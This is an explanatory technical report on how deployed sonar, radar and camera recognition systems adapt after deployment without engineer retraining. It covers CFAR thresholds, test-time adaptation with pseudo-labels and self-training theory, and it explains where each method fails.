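# How deployed autonomous sensors adapt without retraining by engineers, and how that adaptation fails

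## What a sensor can change about itself after deployment

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find and name objects in a sensor's output. Sonars, radars, radio receivers and cameras all use it. Today the software is usually a neural network, a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers (its parameters) that engineers fit to examples before the sensor enters service. Service involves waters, equipment and targets that those examples did not cover. Some sensors can partly compensate on their own by moving a threshold, correcting their input, adjusting part of the network or adding a target to a stored list. These changes can restore lost accuracy or reduce it further, and if the sensor is unattended, nobody is there to notice when they fail.

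### From sound to answer

A passive sonar that classifies ships emits nothing and works only with the sound that reaches its hydrophones (underwater microphones). Engines, shafts and propellers give a ship's noise a pattern of steady tones and a regular rise and fall in loudness as the machinery turns. This pattern is often hard to pick out. *Bio-inspired efficient cyclostationary analysis in machine and underwater acoustic recordings* (2026) describes it as weak, spread over broad frequency bands and masked by other noise. According to *From Continuous Deployment to Queryable Dataset* (2026), a person looking at the recordings cannot cleanly separate ship from background, even within fifteen seconds of the ship's closest approach.

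The sensor first has to detect whether a ship is present. The detector computes a score, such as the energy in a frequency band, and reports a contact when the score passes a threshold. A low threshold catches fainter ships but raises the false alarm rate, the probability of reporting a contact when there is only noise. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) points out that a peak at one hydrophone is weak evidence. An array of hydrophones and a longer observation time provide more. Imaging radars follow a similar order. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that Lincoln Laboratory first proposed in 1993. It screens out empty background, then removes false alarms, then assigns classes.

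For the later steps, Hu, Ding and Jiang (2026), in *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation*, give a worked case. Their system cuts the sound into five-second clips of 40,000 numbers each and turns every clip into four spectrograms, pictures of how the energy at each frequency varies over time. One shows the overall shape of the spectrum, another resolves the low frequencies finely, another keeps only the steady tones, and the last shows how the propeller modulates the noise. Neural networks reduce each picture to 512 numbers, the clip's features. From the features a final layer computes one number a_c for each ship type c and converts these numbers into probabilities:

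p(c) = exp(a_c) / Σ_k exp(a_k)

The type with the largest probability is the answer, and the size of that probability serves as the confidence.

This confidence has a hole in it. The probabilities sum to one over the types on the list, so a submarine played to a classifier of cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs comes out as one of those four, possibly with high confidence. Hu and colleagues therefore compute a second score, which grows with the distance between the clip's features and those of the training clips. One ingredient is the Mahalanobis distance,

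d = min over c of (z − m_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m_c)

where z is the clip's feature vector, m_c is the prototype of class c (the average feature vector of its training clips), and Σ is a covariance matrix that discounts directions in which features vary a lot anyway. If the score exceeds a threshold, the output is "reject"; otherwise it is the most probable type. Classifying known targets while rejecting everything else is open-set recognition. Here the rejection score also does the detector's work, since clips of pure background noise have to land above the threshold too.

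### Training, labels and generalisation

A training example is a clip together with its correct answer, the label. *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from the Automatic Identification System, the radio broadcasts in which ships give their identity and type. It assigned a clip to a ship if that was the only ship within 2 km of the hydrophone, and labelled the clip as background if no ship was within 8 km. Training changes the parameters in small steps that raise the probability of the correct label. The trained and approved recogniser is the source model, and it is a frozen model if its parameters never change after deployment. Few labels are available after deployment, since a submerged submarine, for example, doesn't broadcast its identity.

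The usual accuracy figures for ship sonar overstate generalisation, which is how well a network handles examples that were not in its training set. Recordings of one ship resemble each other, so if some are in the training set and others are in the test set, a network can score well by recognising the individual ship. When Hashemi and colleagues put all of each ship's recordings in the same set, accuracy fell from 71 to 59 per cent on DeepShip, a widely used public collection, and from 89 to 42 per cent on another collection. They also found that doubling the number of different ships in training added about 2.5 points of accuracy, while doubling the hours of audio added about one.

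Hu and colleagues found the same weakness in their own system, which wrongly rejected 30 per cent of clips of known ship types when the training set contained the same vessel and 45 per cent when it did not. A sensor may therefore perform poorly at sea because it encounters new ships of known types, even if conditions have not changed. More varied training data is the obvious remedy, and it is unclear whether any adjustment in the field can replace it.

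### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A shift that develops over time is a form of drift, but "drift" can also mean a different thing, the gradual change in a model as it adapts.

The network's inputs can change even when the ships do not. A replacement hydrophone responds more strongly to some frequencies and less to others, which adds one fixed curve to every spectrum on a logarithmic scale. Hu and colleagues simulated this with random smooth curves of up to 14 decibels, a factor of 25 in power. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) calls this covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the relation p(y|x) between an input and its correct class y does not. The paper's example is a car trained in clear weather and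 driven in fog.

The mix of ship classes can change, for example when more tankers pass. If x is a sound clip and y is the ship's class, p(x|y) stays the same because each class still sounds the same, and only p(y) changes. This changes the correct class probabilities for an ambiguous clip, because p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y) × p(y). Suppose tankers and cargo ships are equally likely to produce a particular clip. A model trained on equal numbers of each gives a 50 per cent probability that the ship is a tanker. In a strait where tankers outnumber cargo ships four to one, the correct probability is 80 per cent.

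New classes can also appear. An unknown vessel belongs to none of the classes on the model's list, so the model has to reject it, and whether it does depends on the rejection score. That score can be unreliable. In one test by Hu and colleagues, a frozen model with a fixed threshold rejected under 18 per cent of the clips it should have rejected.

A deployed sensor has to determine on its own which of these shifts has occurred, because the right response to one is wrong for another. If it mistakes the sound of an unknown ship for the effect of a new hydrophone, its correction makes the ship look more ordinary. Hu and colleagues distinguish the two cases by monitoring the lowest quarter of recent rejection scores, since a few unknown ships raise only the high scores, while a new hydrophone raises them all. This works as long as most of the traffic is of known types, which the sensor cannot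 check.

### What can change, from least to most

| What changes in the field | What stays as approved | Who supplies the correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection or rejection threshold | Everything before the final comparison | Nobody |
| Input normalisation | The whole network | Nobody |
| Some network parameters | Most of the network | The model's own predictions, or an operator |
| Recognition library | The network that computes the features | An operator for a named entry, nobody for an unnamed one |
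| Whole classifier | At most a stored copy of the source model | The model's own predictions, or an operator |

A sensor can adjust its threshold to follow recent scores. The system of Hu and colleagues keeps the latest 600 scores and finds the value that best splits them into a low group and a high group. It then confines that value between the 70th and 99th percentiles of scores recorded on calibration data before deployment. On data like the calibration set, it therefore rejects between 1 and 30 per cent of known clips. Adjusting the threshold is the smallest change in the table, but a threshold with no upper limit can silence the sensor.

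Input normalisation tries to remove the new hydrophone's effect before the sound reaches the network. The same system keeps a running average of how far incoming spectra differ from the average training spectrum, and subtracts a smoothed version of that difference. Each new clip has a weight of one per cent, but a single ship can supply 64 clips in a row in the test data, which then make up 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47 per cent, of the running average. The smoothing protects sharp tones, but the system partly subtracts the broad shape of that ship's spectrum along with the hydrophone's.

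Changing a network's parameters is a bigger step because it usually requires a training target. Without labels, the target is often a pseudo-label, which is the model's own prediction treated as if it were correct. Test-time adaptation is the general name for changing a model during use from the unlabelled inputs it receives, usually one batch (a group of consecutive inputs) at a time. Many of its methods change only the small layers that rescale signals inside the network. For radio and radar, *Cognitive RF Systems* (Haigh, 2026) proposes training the deep network beforehand, freezing it, and retraining only the last layer during the mission, because a deep network cannot learn online from a single example.

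A recognition library is the set of stored signatures that a sensor compares its detections with. *AI for Electromagnetic Warfare* (Courtat, Deveraux and colleagues) describes a radio tool from the French company Thales that extracts a signature from each signal, looks for a match and labels the signal "unknown" if there is none. An operator can then add the new waveform from a few samples, on modest hardware and without changing the network. The paper also describes receivers that learn unfamiliar waveforms during a mission and recognise them on the next encounter. These waveforms have no name until a person gives them one, but sometimes an operator only needs to know that a signal is the same one detected the day before.

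The most extensive change is to update the whole classifier. Hu and colleagues use pseudo-labels to update every parameter of one of their networks after each batch. They use a clip for the update only if its rejection score is low, two versions of the network agree on its type, and that type matches the majority for the same recording. They also limit the network's effect on the output, so that it contributes one eleventh of the final class probability and nothing to the rejection score.

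### What "without retraining" means

People who work on these systems use the phrase "adapt without retraining" loosely. Maharana and colleagues write of models that learn "without retraining from scratch", but these models change their parameters with every batch. The product page for Lockheed Martin's *SensorMAX*, a family of recognition tools that includes a sonar classifier, offers apps that "adapt to new signatures at the edge". Peck's *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (2026) describes a naval exercise in which people on the ground did the adapting by labelling the new sounds and retraining the model. *Lockheed demonstrates AI-enabled sonar classifier updates during RIMPAC*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, calls the same procedure an update.

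This section covers changes made without engineers, mainly those a sensor makes on its own. It compares them with operator-led retraining, in which users update a model in the field from examples they have labelled. Both methods can alter the same parameters within minutes. But an operator's label adds information from outside the sensor, perhaps from a periscope or a second ship. A pseudo-label is the model's own output used as a label, so if the model is wrong about a ship, the pseudo-label repeats the error.

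### Why anyone wants it

A sensor's link to base can fail. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Department of Defense Successfully Deploys Commercial AI Solutions* (2024) describes a project for unmanned naval vehicles that must operate with intermittent or no communications. Even a reliable link may have too little bandwidth, since the receivers that Courtat and colleagues consider can produce around a terabit of data per second.

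Threats also change faster than the files that describe them. During the Cold War, forces sent a new signal back to a laboratory and waited weeks or months for the fix, DefenseScoop (2024) reports. An American colonel told Breaking Defense and other reporters in 2023 that the Air Force had updated its F-15s and B-52s quarterly, and that its "moonshot" was to do so in three hours. In that time, a frontline unit would have to send in its data, specialists would have to analyse it and devise a counter, and new files would have to go out in a different format for each kind of aircraft. *US Air Force says it’s on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates* (Losey, 2024) reports that by June 2024 the same officer thought the goal was within reach. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the time to retrain target recognition for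 the Navy's underwater drones was cut from six months to a few days.

These gains illustrate the need for self-adaptation, but they weaken the case for it just as much. If engineers can respond in three hours, a sensor with a working link has less reason to change by itself. The case still holds when the link is down or when conditions change faster than outside help can arrive.

Changing conditions account for much of that remainder. Navy SBIR's notice *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments* acknowledges that current recognisers, built for uniform seabeds with little marine life, do worse in cluttered coastal water. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025), which comes from neither a buyer nor a seller, notes that ship classifiers that are nearly perfect under matched conditions lose at least ten points of accuracy when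 the range or seabed depth changes.

Different kinds of evidence disagree on whether adaptation wins those points back, so they appear separately below: theory, then benchmarks and experiments on recordings, then field trials and official rules. Hu and colleagues encountered one of these disagreements. Adaptation methods built for photographs raised accuracy when clips from many ships arrived shuffled together, but did worse than the frozen model when the same clips arrived ship by ship, as they do at sea.

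## Theory: detection thresholds set from the surrounding noise

Radars adapted their detection thresholds to their surroundings decades before they contained neural networks. The method, called constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detection, is simple enough to calculate exactly when it works and when it fails. According to TU Berlin's *CFAR Detection*, it dates from a 1968 paper by Finn and Johnson. *Waveform Design for 6G ISAC Systems Under Full-Duplex Residual Self-Interference* (2026) notes that most radar systems still use it. *Lightweight Range-Angle Imaging Based Algorithm for Quasi-Static Human Detection* (2026) gives the same formula for using a low-cost radar to find a person lying on a sofa.

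### A threshold that follows the noise

A radar sorts its echoes by arrival time into cells, each covering a short stretch of range. Most cells contain no target, only noise from the receiver and clutter, which is unwanted echo from sea or land. Both count as noise here. Suppose the noise power z in a cell follows an exponential distribution with mean m. The probability that it exceeds a threshold T is then

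Pr(z > T) = exp(−T/m)

If m is known, the designer can get any false alarm rate P by setting T = m ln(1/P). But m changes as the receiver warms up and the antenna turns. Levanon, in *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR)*, gives the example of a fixed threshold set for a false alarm rate of 0.00001. If the noise doubles in amplitude, its power quadruples, the exponent shrinks to a quarter, and the false alarm rate rises to 0.056, or about one false alarm in every 18 empty cells.

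The cell-averaging detector estimates m from the neighbourhood. To test one cell, it takes the powers z₁ to z_N in N neighbouring cells, computes their average A, and reports a target if the power in the tested cell exceeds aA. The multiplier a has to allow for the fact that A is only an estimate. For a given A, the false alarm probability is exp(−aA/m). Averaging this over all the values that A might take gives a product of N factors, one per neighbour, because the neighbours are independent. Each factor equals 1/(1 + a/N), so

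P = (1 + a/N)^(−N), and therefore a = N(P^(−1/N) − 1)

The false alarm rate does not depend on the mean m, so it is the same in calm and rough water, and nobody has to adjust the radar for either. Few later adaptive methods have a guarantee this strong.

For N = 16 and P = 0.0001, a is about 12.45. If the mean noise power is 1, the threshold averages 12.45, whereas it could be 9.21 if the mean were known in advance. The threshold is higher because the radar has to estimate the mean, and this makes faint targets harder to detect. Using more neighbours reduces the difference (for N = 32, a is about 10.67), but a wider window is more likely to include something other than noise.

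The guarantee depends on three assumptions: the noise powers are independent, they follow the exponential distribution, and they have the same mean in every cell, including the tested one. Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, explains that the exponential distribution suited the coarse radars of the 1960s. At higher resolution, sea clutter had a longer tail of strong spikes, and the old detectors either lost their constant false alarm rate or missed too many targets. Designers have since found detectors that keep the rate constant for several spikier distributions, but designers still have to assume a family of distributions in advance. A detector can estimate the shape of the tail during operation, but Levanon warns that the estimate is poor. Using it is likely to reduce sensitivity more than assuming the spikiest clutter expected.

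### When a neighbour is a target

If one of the 16 neighbours contains a strong target of power 100 and the other 15 have power 1, the average rises to 115/16, or about 7.2, and the threshold to about 89.5. A target of power 60 in the tested cell then goes undetected, although it would have clearly exceeded the usual threshold. Engineers call this masking. The radar still reports the stronger target, because the weaker one raises the threshold for the stronger target's cell only to about 58. The operator therefore sees one contact and no sign of a second.

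Several targets of equal power can hide one another. With these settings, each target adds a/N = 0.78 times its own power to its neighbours' thresholds. If three such targets lie within one another's windows, the threshold for each is at least 1.56 times its own power, so the radar reports none of them, however strong they are.

A single large target can also mask itself by spilling into the cells next to it. To reduce this, detectors usually leave a few guard cells on either side of the tested cell out of the average. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025), for example, uses 56 neighbours and 25 guard cells. Guard cells don't prevent masking by a second target further away.

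### The border between quiet and noisy regions

The other failure needs no second target. At a coastline or the edge of a rain shower, the neighbours do not all have the same mean. If neighbour j has mean m_j and the tested cell has mean m₀, the product in the derivation becomes

P = Π_j 1/(1 + (a/N) m_j/m₀)

Suppose the noise has a mean power of 1 on the quiet side of a boundary and 10 on the noisy side, and the tested cell lies just inside the noisy region with eight neighbours on each side. The quiet neighbours lower the threshold, which raises the false alarm rate to about 0.0055, or 55 times the rate the designer chose. A thousand such cells along a coast would produce five or six false alarms per scan instead of one every ten scans.

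Just inside the quiet region, the threshold is too high instead. The average is 5.5, which puts the threshold at about 68, so the target of power 60 is missed again. Weinberg found the same pattern in simulations with 32 neighbours. As noisy cells entered the window, the false alarm rate first fell below the intended rate, then jumped above it when the tested cell itself became noisy, and returned to the intended rate once noise filled the window.

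### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to average the two sides separately. Using the larger average reduces false alarms at borders but makes masking worse, and it lowers sensitivity by 0.1 to 0.3 decibels in uniform noise, according to Levanon. Using the smaller average reveals a target masked from one side but produces more false alarms at borders. To choose between them, a designer has to guess which problem will occur more often.

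Ordered statistics, which Rohling proposed in 1983, replace the average with a single reading. The detector sorts the neighbours by power and multiplies one of them, for example the 12th smallest of 16, by a constant (about 11.1 for P = 0.0001). A very strong neighbour then counts as one more high reading, whatever its power. Censoring discards the highest readings before averaging. Levanon's version counts each discarded reading as equal to the highest one kept. For P = 0.0001 and noise of mean power 1, the average thresholds are as follows.

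| Neighbours of power 100, out of 16 | Plain average | 12th smallest reading | Four highest censored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 89.5 | 16.5 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 321 | 34.4 | 28.2 |
| 5 | 398 | 1,108 | 590 |

With up to four strong neighbours, both remedies keep the threshold well below 60 and find the target that the plain average misses. With a fifth, they do worse than the plain average, so the designer has to guess how many targets might fall in one window. *CT-CFAR* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out the same weakness. In clean noise, ordered statistics need a target about one decibel stronger than averaging does (roughly a quarter more power), and sorting takes extra computing time. The two remedies performed almost equally in Levanon's simulations. At a false alarm rate of about 0.001 with ten neighbours, ordered statistics found 74.7 per cent of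 targets and censoring found 75.3 per cent. Going from ten neighbours to 30 made more difference, raising both to about 82 per cent.

A more ambitious approach is to work out which cells contain targets while estimating the noise. *Adaptive Radar Detection in joint Range and Azimuth* (Yan, Hao and colleagues, 2025) starts by giving every cell an even chance of containing a target. Its procedure estimates the noise, uses that estimate to revise each cell's probability, and repeats both steps four times. If a cell probably contains a target, the procedure subtracts the estimated target before using the cell to estimate the noise. A penalty keeps the procedure from identifying too many cells as targets.

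In simulations with 24 cells and three targets, the method classified at least 90 per cent of target positions correctly when the targets were 15 decibels above the noise, and nearly all at 20 decibels. The false alarm rate stayed near the intended 0.001 even when the clutter's strength and correlation differed from the values used to set the threshold. The method needs more computation and a more detailed model. The simulations gave all 24 cells the same noise statistics, so they did not test the method at a border where those statistics change.

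### A detector from 2026

*SA-GLRT-D* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses another source of contamination. The radar measures range and velocity on a two-dimensional grid, and a strong target leaks some of its energy into nearby cells. This leakage raises the noise estimate and can also look like extra targets.

The detector starts with the strongest cell and fits the pattern that a single target would leave, including the leakage, to the five-by-five patch around that cell. It then compares how probable the readings are with and without a target. If the ratio passes a threshold, the detector records the target, subtracts its fitted pattern from the grid and moves on to the strongest remaining cell. It stops when a cell fails the test.

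Zhu and colleagues simulated scenes with 100 targets each and averaged the results over a range of signal strengths. Their detector found 65 per cent of the targets, compared with 59 per cent for ordered statistics and 50 per cent for a trimmed average, which drops the highest and lowest readings. It also raised far fewer false alarms, with 0.18 per thousand empty cells compared with 5.8 for ordered statistics and 4.7 for the trimmed average. As a result, 87 per cent of its reports were real targets, compared with about 40 per cent for the other two. A faster version performed about as well but still took roughly twice as long to run as CT-CFAR, the group's detector from the year before. The simulated noise was uniform, so the results cover crowding and leakage but not borders between noise levels. The detector also picked out weak reflections close to strong ones in a physical test, but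 only in one indoor scene, a classroom with one person standing in front of the radar.

The more elaborate detector has no formula linking its threshold to its false alarm rate, so Zhu and colleagues simulated noise and set the threshold at a value that the test score rarely exceeds. They aimed for a false alarm rate of about 3 per cent but measured 0.018 per cent, probably because the detector tests only the strongest remaining cell and stops at the first failure. For the classroom test, they recorded real noise without targets by pointing the radar at the sky.

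Neural networks can do the averaging too. Chen, Sato and Peng (2026), in *Hermitian Positive Definite Neural Networks for Matrix-CFAR Geometric Signal Detection*, describe each neighbouring cell by a matrix of correlations and train a network to combine these matrices into one background estimate. They trained it only on simulated clutter and tested it on real sea clutter. Compared with six conventional ways of averaging the matrices, the network detected targets better in three cases, about as well in two and slightly worse in one, and it was faster in all but one. The network's parameters stay fixed in use, and the detector adapts because the network computes a new background estimate from the neighbours of each tested cell.

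### The parked vehicle

A fixed camera can use the same idea with past frames in place of neighbouring cells. For each pixel it stores a background brightness B and updates it with every new frame I:

B_new = (1 − r)B + rI

Here r is the update rate. The camera marks a pixel as part of a moving object if I differs from B by more than a threshold. B follows slow changes in daylight, so the camera marks a vehicle driving through but not the gradual change in light.

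If the vehicle stops, it passes into the background as well. Suppose that it differs from the road by D = 100 grey levels and the threshold is 25. After n frames the remaining difference is D(1 − r)ⁿ, which falls below the threshold when

n > ln(25/100) / ln(1 − r)

With r = 0.01, that takes 138 frames, or 5.5 seconds at 25 frames a second. The camera then stops detecting the vehicle. If the vehicle drives off after a long stop, the bare road differs from the stored background, and the camera falsely reports an object for another 5.5 seconds.

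A lower rate of 0.001 keeps the stopped vehicle visible for about 55 seconds, but the background then adapts too slowly to changes in the light. If a cloud darkens the scene by 50 grey levels over ten seconds, the background lags by about 18 levels at the higher rate, which is within the threshold. At the lower rate it lags by about 44, and the detector falsely flags the whole picture. No single rate can both prevent this false alarm and keep a vehicle visible while it is stopped for half a minute.

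The designer could let the camera update its background estimate only at pixels where it detects no object. The parked vehicle then stays detected indefinitely, but so does a patch of fresh tarmac or the shadow of a new building, because the camera has classed it as an object and never updates those pixels. The rule prevents contamination only if the camera already distinguishes objects from background correctly.

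Radar has the same difficulty. High readings on one side of a tested cell may come from a target, which the noise estimate should leave out, or from rougher water, which it should include. Correcting for masking therefore means excluding high readings, while correcting for border errors means including them, and it is not always possible to tell from the readings alone which is needed. Adaptation is reliable when the data it learns from contain no targets. Similarly, updating a class prototype in a recognition library is reliable when the signals used belong to that class. Zhu and colleagues could keep targets out of their data by pointing their radar at an empty sky, but a submerged sonar usually has to estimate its background from water that may contain the ship it is meant to detect.

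## Theory: what can be learned from signals without labels

A detector needs only a noise level from its surroundings, but a classifier needs a boundary between classes. The sounds that a sonar records after deployment are not labelled with the ships that made them, so they cannot improve the classifier by themselves. A typical network learns p(y|x), the probability of each class y for an input x. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026) points out that this kind of training cannot use unlabelled inputs without an added assumption about how inputs relate to classes.

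The usual addition is the cluster assumption, which is that inputs fall into dense regions separated by sparse gaps, and that nearly all inputs in one dense region belong to the same class. If both hold, a decision boundary (the line where the classifier switches from one answer to another) should lie in a gap, and unlabelled inputs show where the gaps are. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen et al., 2026) says that entropy minimisation, which adapts a network by making its answers more confident, pushes boundaries towards these gaps.

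The assumption doesn't determine which class each cluster belongs to. Ten clusters can be matched to ten classes in 3,628,800 ways, and all of them fit the unlabelled inputs equally well. The match has to come from the source model, so adaptation works only if that model still labels most of each cluster correctly when conditions change.

### Slow drift and a sudden jump

Suppose a sonar reduces each clip to one number. The values are very close to −1 for cargo ships and +1 for tankers, and the boundary between them is at 0. Then the hydrophone develops an offset that raises every value by the same amount and grows by 0.4 per step. At each step the sonar uses its current boundary to label the new clips, averages the values in each group, and moves the boundary to the midpoint of the two averages.

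| Step | Cargo ships | Tankers | Old boundary | New boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Every pseudo-label stays correct as long as the drift stays at 0.4 per step. A frozen model with its boundary at 0 would classify every ship as a tanker from the third step on.

If the offset jumps by 1.2 in a single step, the two classes land at 0.2 and 2.2, both above the boundary, and the sensor labels every clip "tanker". It then has only one group to average, and any boundary below 0.2 agrees with all its labels, so more clips need not correct the error.

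A different method could put the boundary in the gap that remains between 0.2 and 2.2, but it would have to assume that both classes are still passing and that the offset moved them equally. The same two clusters would appear if the cargo ships had left and two new kinds of tanker had arrived.

The sensor can follow a jump of at most half the distance between the classes, which is 1 here. Slow drift can also act as a jump, depending on the traffic. If the offset grows by 0.4 a day and no ship passes for three days, the classifier receives the change as a single jump of 1.2. Three days with only tankers have the same effect, because the sensor receives signals from only one group.

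### How errors grow under gradual shift

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, extended this picture to inputs with many dimensions and to classes that overlap a little. Their procedure, gradual self-training, labels each new set of inputs with the current classifier, trains a new classifier on those labels and repeats this T times. Their guarantee needs several conditions:

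- The classifiers are linear, with weights of total length at most R. This makes them aim for a margin of 1/R between the boundary and the data.
- From one step to the next, the examples of each class move by at most ρ, which is smaller than the margin.
- At every step, some linear classifier separates the classes with a loss no greater than the source model's original loss.
- The inputs have a bounded average size B, and the mix of classes never changes.

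The loss of an example is 0 if it is on the correct side of the boundary by at least the margin, 1 if it is on the wrong side, and something in between otherwise. Let α₀ be the average loss of the source model and n the number of unlabelled examples at each step. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss after T steps is at most

β^(T+1) × (α₀ + (4BR + √(2 ln(2T/δ)))/√n), where β = 2/(1 − ρR)

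The fraction containing n is the amount that limited data adds to the bound. In the drifting hydrophone example, the margin is 1 and ρ is 0.4, so β is about 3.3. If the source model has no loss and data are unlimited, the bound is zero, which matches the table above. If the source model instead has a loss of 1 per cent, the bound is 37 per cent after two steps and over 100 per cent after three, so it no longer guarantees anything.

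This pessimism is partly justified, because Kumar and colleagues constructed a case that meets all the conditions, yet the loss doubles every two steps even with unlimited unlabelled data. A loss of 1 per cent then reaches 50 per cent by the fourteenth step. They also showed that a single round of self-training can double the loss when the data have not shifted at all, so a sensor that adapts in stable conditions risks a higher loss for no gain.

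Under stronger assumptions, errors do not accumulate. If each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, the classes stay well apart, the shifts are small and unlabelled data are unlimited, then a classifier that starts close to the best one reaches the best one again at every step.

In experiments, self-training worked better when it followed a change gradually. Kumar and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits rotated by up to 5 degrees and tested it on digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Without further training, the network classified 32 per cent correctly. Self-training directly on the strongly rotated digits raised this to 33 per cent, and gradual self-training through the angles in between raised it to 88 per cent. On portraits from American school yearbooks, where styles changed over nearly seven decades, accuracy was 75 per cent without further training, 77 per cent with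 direct self-training and 84 per cent with gradual self-training.

Gradual self-training lost this advantage in a test where strongly rotated digits gradually replaced upright ones, with no digits at intermediate angles. It scored 33.5 per cent, about the same as the direct method. An ageing hydrophone resembles the first experiment because it alters every ship's sound a little at a time, whereas a new kind of vessel that slowly becomes common resembles the second.

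He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential growth with linear growth. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the final error is

ε₀ + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

where ε₀ is the source model's error and Δ is the average distance between one step's data and the next. The analysis, which first appeared in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), allows more kinds of loss. It also covers neural networks, provided that their output cannot change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

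The new bound limits the harm that adaptation can do, but it does not show that a sensor does better by adapting than by leaving its model alone. He and colleagues also prove that the error of any fixed classifier of this kind grows by at most a constant times the distance that the data have moved, so a frozen model's error is at most ε₀ plus a constant times TΔ, with no further terms.

The two analyses also treat pseudo-labels differently. Kumar and colleagues round each prediction to a definite class. He and colleagues use the classifier's raw output, which the old classifier already fits exactly without any change. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the bounds. It also affects accuracy in practice, which on a version of the rotated digits was 84 per cent with definite labels and 44 per cent with probabilities.

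If a sensor divides N clips equally among T updates, each update gets N/T clips, and the term T/√n in the linear bound becomes T^1.5/√N. Four times as many updates make that term eight times as large. But with too few updates, even slow drift produces large changes in the data from one update to the next. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that removing the middle stage of the rotated digits reduced accuracy more than the other changes tested on that stage.

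### Why some assumption is unavoidable

A general bound on the error after a shift has three parts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it as the cleanest starting point for the theory:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + d/2 + λ

Here d measures how much the old and new inputs differ in ways that matter to the type of classifier in use, and λ is the lowest total error that any single classifier of that type can achieve on the old and new data together. Engineers can measure the error on old data before deployment, and the sensor can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but nobody can measure λ without labels from the field.

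Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a better algorithm cannot always avoid this problem. Without field labels, no algorithm can guarantee success under covariate shift, which leaves p(y|x) unchanged, if the only other assumption is that d is small. The same is true if the only other assumption is that λ is small.

One of their examples uses a single number per input. Suppose the training clips have the values 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, and all come from cargo ships. The clips in the field have the values 0.00, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, and all come from tankers. The two sets of values look almost identical, so d is tiny. Covariate shift holds because no value changes its class. Yet a classifier that fits the training clips is wrong about nearly every clip in the field. The condition that fails is a small λ, because no single threshold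 classifies both sets well.

This example is artificial, but it weakens the most common justification for test-time adaptation, which is covariate shift. Maharana and colleagues, for instance, limit their survey to covariate shift. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), covariate shift cannot replace either of the other two assumptions and is redundant when both hold. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample showing that making old and new data look alike inside the network is not enough either.

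The relation between inputs and classes can also change while the inputs stay the same. Maharana and colleagues give the example of road features that mean "safe" in dry weather and "unsafe" in wet weather. If the features look the same in both conditions, no amount of unlabelled data can reveal the change.

### More tankers or a new hydrophone

For a sonar, the most practical version of this problem is distinguishing a change in traffic from a change in equipment. Suppose the classifier relies on one tone, which it detects in 80 per cent of tanker clips and 20 per cent of cargo ship clips. With equal numbers of each, it detects the tone in half of all clips. Later, that share rises to 74 per cent.

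One explanation is that tankers now make up 90 per cent of the traffic (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74). Another is that the traffic is unchanged, but a more sensitive hydrophone now detects the tone in 98 per cent of tanker clips and 50 per cent of cargo ship clips. If the clips are independent, the unlabelled data have the same distribution in both cases. But a clip without the tone has a 69 per cent chance of coming from a tanker in the first case and a 4 per cent chance in the second, so the best classification changes from tanker to cargo ship.

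Jhawar and Wang (2026) proved in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* that if two equally likely situations produce the same evidence but need different actions, any method that chooses whether to adapt will choose wrongly at least half the time. A larger network or more unlabelled data of the same kind cannot help.

They also worked out a case in which the evidence is only partly ambiguous. Two classes have Gaussian distributions centred on −1 and +1, and the sensor either keeps its boundary at 0 or moves it to the mean of the new inputs. That mean rises to 0.4 if the sensor acquires an offset of 0.4 or if the upper class grows to 70 per cent of the inputs. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the error rates are as follows.

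| Cause of the change | Boundary stays at 0 | Boundary moves to 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor offset of 0.4 | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| Upper class grows to 70% | 2.3% | 8.1% |

When the class mix changes, the boundary should move slightly the other way, to about −0.1, because an ambiguous input is now more likely to belong to the upper class. A sensor needs the whole distribution, not just the mean, to determine which row applies, because an offset moves both peaks while a new mix changes only their heights. The single tone in the earlier example provides no such evidence.

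Information from outside the recordings can show whether the hydrophone or the mix of ships changed. A maintenance log shows whether anyone replaced the hydrophone, and a calibration sound of known loudness tests it directly. If the sea itself has stayed the same, a change in the background noise between ships points to a new hydrophone rather than a new mix of ships. Ship identity broadcasts can show the mix of surface traffic.

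Even when an offset is the true cause, correcting a small one can do more harm than good, because the sensor has to estimate it from a limited number of clips. Jhawar and Wang calculate that the correction helps only when the offset exceeds about √(μ² + σ²)/√n, where n is the number of clips and the classes lie at −μ and +μ with standard deviation σ. In the example, this threshold is about 0.22 for 25 clips and 0.11 for 100.

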